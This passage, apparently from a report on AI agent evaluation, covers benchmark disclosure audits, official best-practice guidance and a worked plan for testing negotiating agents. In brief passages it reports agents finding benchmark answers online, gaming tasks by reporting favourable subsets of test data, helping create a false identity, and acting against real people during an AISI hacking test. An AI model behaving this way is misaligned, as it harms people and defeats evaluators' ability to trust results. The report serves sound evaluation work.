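They then checked how much twelve well-known benchmark papers disclose. Eight introduce agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA. The other four introduce older, static tests that involve no tools or environment, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU. They scored each paper in five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

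| Field | What a reader needs to know | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, set of tasks, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Prompts, tools, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | How many failures there were of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
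| **Average** | | **0.38** | **0.66** |

A gap in any of these fields can make two scores impossible to compare. If a report doesn't identify the version of the benchmark, a score of 50% on τ-bench's airline tasks could refer to the original 50 tasks, the 26 that Princeton's leaderboard kept, or Sierra's corrected set. Evaluators also often run only part of a large benchmark to save money, which is reasonable as long as they say so.

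The most common omission in descriptions of the harness was a fixed identifier for the software environment, such as a digest. A digest is a code computed from the environment's contents, so it changes whenever they do, while a label such as "latest" can stay the same when the software changes. None of the eight agent papers gave a digest, so someone who repeats the evaluation may unknowingly give the agent a different environment.

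The date matters because a company can replace the model behind a name such as "gpt-4o", so two papers may report results for different models under the same name. Cost matters because an agent that uses a hundred times as many tokens as another may score 3 points higher just because of the extra tokens. None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the agents. The failure breakdown shows why a score is low. Two buyers that each miss 20% of the possible deals have the same deal rate, even if one misses them because of formatting errors and the other because it holds out for better prices.

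The harness field, which applies only to agents, slightly raises the agent average, which would be 0.36 without it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field lowers the average. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from cost and benchmark identity.

The averages are rough, because one person scored twelve papers in a single pass. Some of the scoring looks inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers got different scores for inference settings, 0.5 for one and 1 for the other, although both state the sampling method and number of attempts and omit the software that ran the open models. The auditor counted training costs as full disclosure for MBPP, a set of programming problems, but as none for SWE-bench. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor read only the abstract and the code repository, so would have missed any cost figures in the body of the paper.

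The audit also covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later papers that report scores on them may disclose more. Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that disclosing a method does not make it correct; a paper could get full marks for an exact description of a broken grader.

None of the eight agent papers is mainly about social interaction. The five fields would not be enough for a negotiation or customer-service test, because the score also depends on the partners. An evaluator should report the model, prompt and settings of each partner and any LLM judge in as much detail as those of the agent being tested.

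### What official bodies ask for

On 30 January 2026, NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until 31 March. Its voluntary practices apply to language models and agents, and cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. On 7 August, NIST published another draft document, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests, including tests of agents.

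The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the first NIST draft and dates from July. The Network consists of government AI institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators:

- define the ability they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, and say what the definition leaves out;
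- adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another;
- check LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample;
- run several trials of each task and report the uncertainty;
- keep complete logs of the agent and the judge, with versions and settings;
- read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results.

The Network also regards preregistration, or settling the plan before collecting data, as best practice. Agent evaluations are formally outside the document's scope, but the Network says many of the practices apply to them and refers readers to other papers, including Zhu and colleagues' checklist paper. The advice is mostly about single models answering test items, so an evaluator has to look elsewhere for help choosing partners.

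As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. That split would work badly for a small social benchmark, since a set of 50 negotiation scenarios would have only 10 to 15 left for the final result. The Network adds that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage, so a small benchmark should put most of its scenarios in the final test.

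The institutes have also jointly tested agents, mainly to learn about methods. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, which had nine participating members. In one part, two agents did 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks tested whether the agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. People and two LLM judges decided whether each agent had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one LLM judge disagreed with the human verdict in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%.

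The judges were usually too lenient, as GPT-4 was in SOTOPIA, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter than people. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The human verdicts were also imperfect, because annotators sometimes disagreed about the same transcript. Each agent did each task only once per language, so a difference of 2 percentage points would be about three tasks.

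In the other part of the exercise, two models attempted each of a set of hacking tasks ten times. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This is roughly as expected, because more attempts don't reduce the error from having few tasks. The result comes from two models and one kind of task, so it doesn't establish five attempts as a general rule.

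### What a shared harness found

Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) shows what evaluators can learn by recording costs and reading logs. The team built one harness that could run many agents and benchmarks and record every model call. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks, for about $40,000. The models are from 2025, so the rankings are out of date, but the problems with the evaluations are still relevant.

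More reasoning left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons, about what one would expect if it made no difference on average. The most expensive model run was among the best choices for its cost on only one of the nine benchmarks.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the harness has a large effect. In runs that changed only the harness, one built for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another. Their main example is weaker evidence because it compares two web agents that differed in both model and harness. One cost $171 to test and the other $1,577, and their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

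Some problems were visible in the logs but not in the scores. In eight cases, agents found the answers to a benchmark's questions online. Other agents used the wrong credit card to book a flight. On τ-bench, an agent from the official code repository had real test tasks among the examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they had to discard the agent's results. Reading a few transcripts from a small trial first might have saved the money.

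NIST has built a similar tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating, but preventing cheating is better. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents try to improve scientific prediction models. In a pilot, they found serious gaming in 5 of 12 tasks, such as reporting results for only a favourable part of the test data. They then repaired the tasks, hid the test data, and had separate agents score the work and inspect the logs. The inspections found no gaming in the main runs. In a negotiation test, the equivalent precaution is to make sure the agent can't read the seller's price limit or the judge's instructions.

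### A plan for testing a negotiating agent

Suppose a company must choose between two agents, A and B, to buy second-hand furniture for its customers. The numbers below are invented, but a real test would follow the same steps.

The company should first write down the claim that the score is meant to support. Here, the claim might be that A gets a larger share of the available gain than B when buying furniture from people, and is no less honest. The company should also decide how large a difference would matter, such as 0.05 of the gap between the two sides' limits, which is $2 when the gap is $40. It doesn't have to test labour disputes or long-term business relationships, because the claim doesn't cover them.

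Next, it should list the other reasons why A might get a higher score, and make sure that the test can detect each one.

| Rival explanation | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| The sellers happened to suit A | Use several kinds of seller, the same ones for both agents |
| A accepts any offer | Include negotiations with no acceptable price |
| A used more tokens | Give B the same budget |
| A's developer had tuned it on the test | Use scenarios and sellers that neither developer has seen |
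| The LLM judge likes A's style | Have code score the money, and check the judge against people |
| A deceived the sellers | Compare its statements with the facts of the scenario |
| A was lucky | Fix the number of runs in advance |

The company writes 120 scenarios based on recent listings. It uses 20 to adjust prompts and fix bugs, and keeps 100 for the final test. A deal is possible in 70 of those 100 and impossible in the other 30. Two of the five sellers are simple programs, one that concedes steadily and one that stops after its third offer. The other three are language models from different developers. As in the Concordia Contest, none of the sellers is available for practice. Each agent meets every seller twice in every test scenario, which makes 100 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 episodes per agent.

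Interpreting these scores requires several baselines. The simplest are an agent that always walks away, one that accepts every offer, and the fixed 30% concession rule. If A is a team, with one model planning and another writing the messages, the company should also test a single model with the same number of tokens. People should also play the buyer against the same sellers, in a random sample of scenarios rather than a selected set like SOTOPIA's hard tasks.

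### Checking the grader

Code can calculate each agent's share of the gain, but the company needs an LLM judge to rate honesty, say from 0 to 10. Two people should independently rate a random sample of about 200 episodes for each agent, without knowing which agent they are rating.

A random sample may contain few serious lies. If they occur in 5% of episodes, 200 episodes will contain about 10. If a judge catches 8 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 44% to 97%. The company could add 50 transcripts that each contain a planted lie. If the judge catches 40 of those, the interval narrows to 66–90%, although planted lies may be easier to spot than real ones.

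The human ratings can also correct the judge's average, a technique called prediction-powered inference, which the Network suggests evaluators consider. Let J be the judge's average over all *N* episodes, and let D be the average of the human score minus the judge's score over the *n* episodes that people rated. Then

corrected average = J + D

If the judge averages 7.8 and people score the same episodes 1.9 points lower, the corrected average is 5.9. If the episodes are independent and *n* is much smaller than *N*, the standard error is approximately

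SE = √(σ_J²/N + σ_D²/n)

where σ_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and σ_D that of the differences. Suppose that human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 2 and correlate at 0.875, which makes σ_D equal to 1. With 1,000 episodes and 200 human ratings, the standard error is √(4/1,000 + 1/200), or 0.095. The 200 human ratings alone would give 0.141, and it would take about 440 of them to match the combined figure.

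The benefit depends on how closely the judge's scores correlate with human ratings. At a correlation of 0.71, which GPT-4 had on goal completion in SOTOPIA, the standard error is about 0.125, only slightly smaller than with the human ratings alone. The company also needs a separate correction for each agent, because the judge may score one too high relative to the other.

### Fixing the plan and publishing the results

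The company can use its trial scenarios to estimate how much scores vary, and so how many episodes it needs. It should fix that number before the final test. If it instead checks the results after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, it will declare a winner about 14% of the time even when the agents are equally good. It should also choose its main score in advance, because with a dozen to choose from, one will often favour A by chance.

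The published results should include every transcript, the prompts, and the exact versions and settings of the agents, sellers and judge. They should also give the dates, the cost per episode and the number of failures of each kind, with failed model calls counted separately from bad decisions. Most of this can be recorded automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide add-ons of about 30 lines that save such a record after every run in two open-source harnesses. They also provide a program that checks for missing fields, but it would accept an implausible value, such as a temperature of 999, so someone still has to read the record.

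### What to do first when money is short

The Network calls it an open question which steps evaluators with little money should put first. The evidence on social benchmarks suggests an order.

Narrowing the claim, running a few trivial baselines and spending an hour reading transcripts take very little effort and can reveal the largest errors. For example, testing an agent that does nothing would have shown τ-bench's developers that it passes 38% of the airline tasks. Saving the settings and logs also takes very little effort, but it can't be done afterwards.

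The next priority is to test with a wider range of partners, which doesn't have to require more episodes. In the earlier example, spreading the same number of episodes across five partners instead of one nearly halved the standard error.

After that, if an LLM judge contributes to the main score, the money should go to human ratings of perhaps 50 to 100 episodes. If code can measure what matters, dropping the judge is cheaper.

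The company can leave out extra judges, since Bodhwani and colleagues found that averaging four judges did not reduce errors. It can also leave out the human buyers if it only has to choose between A and B, but it would need them to support a claim that A bargains as well as a person.

### Where the requirements conflict

Realistic tests are harder to repeat. In the joint testing exercise, Seah and colleagues wrote the agents' tools by hand, because tools simulated by a language model gave different outputs each time. This made the test more consistent but less realistic. For example, agents used GitHub's real search syntax, which the hand-written search tool did not support. Some agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One helped create a false identity while describing the task as an exercise.

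Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in a hacking test because real attackers would have it, and some of the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs live. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for such incidents, including plans to shut agents down and notify the people affected.

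The most realistic test for the furniture company would be to have both agents negotiate on a real marketplace. But this would involve sellers who had not agreed to take part, and the company couldn't repeat a negotiation because each chair sells only once. It would do better to compare the agents by having them negotiate with fixed simulated sellers, then check the result with people who have agreed to take part.

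Publishing an evaluation's data makes its faults easier to find but also lets models learn the answers. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation keeps its test data private to prevent this (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh (2026) argues for openness because outsiders can't easily check or build on private methods, code and data. Both concerns are justified, since public tasks allowed outside researchers to find many of τ-bench's faults and agents on Princeton's leaderboard to find answers online.

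Publishing transcripts makes the conflict worse, since a transcript of a negotiation reveals most of the scenario. One compromise is to publish the code that generates scenarios and some examples, but release the final scenarios and transcripts only when a new set replaces them. An independent auditor could check the private set in the meantime. Negotiation tests are easier to refresh because code can draw new price limits for every release, so a model that has memorised the old limits gains little.

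Human partners provide the best evidence for a claim about people, but they are expensive. Suppose that a simulated negotiation costs $0.20, a ten-minute conversation with a person costs $2.50, and an agent's share of the gain has a standard deviation of 0.3 across episodes. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between two agents with 80% probability would take about 565 human conversations per agent, or roughly $2,800 in total. Running 2,000 simulated episodes would cost $400.

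With 100 human conversations per agent, the company would pay $500 but could reliably detect only differences of about 0.12 or more, which is nearly $5 on a $40 gap. That is too imprecise to confirm a small lead, but it may be enough to reveal a serious weakness, such as an agent that gives in whenever a seller claims to have another buyer.
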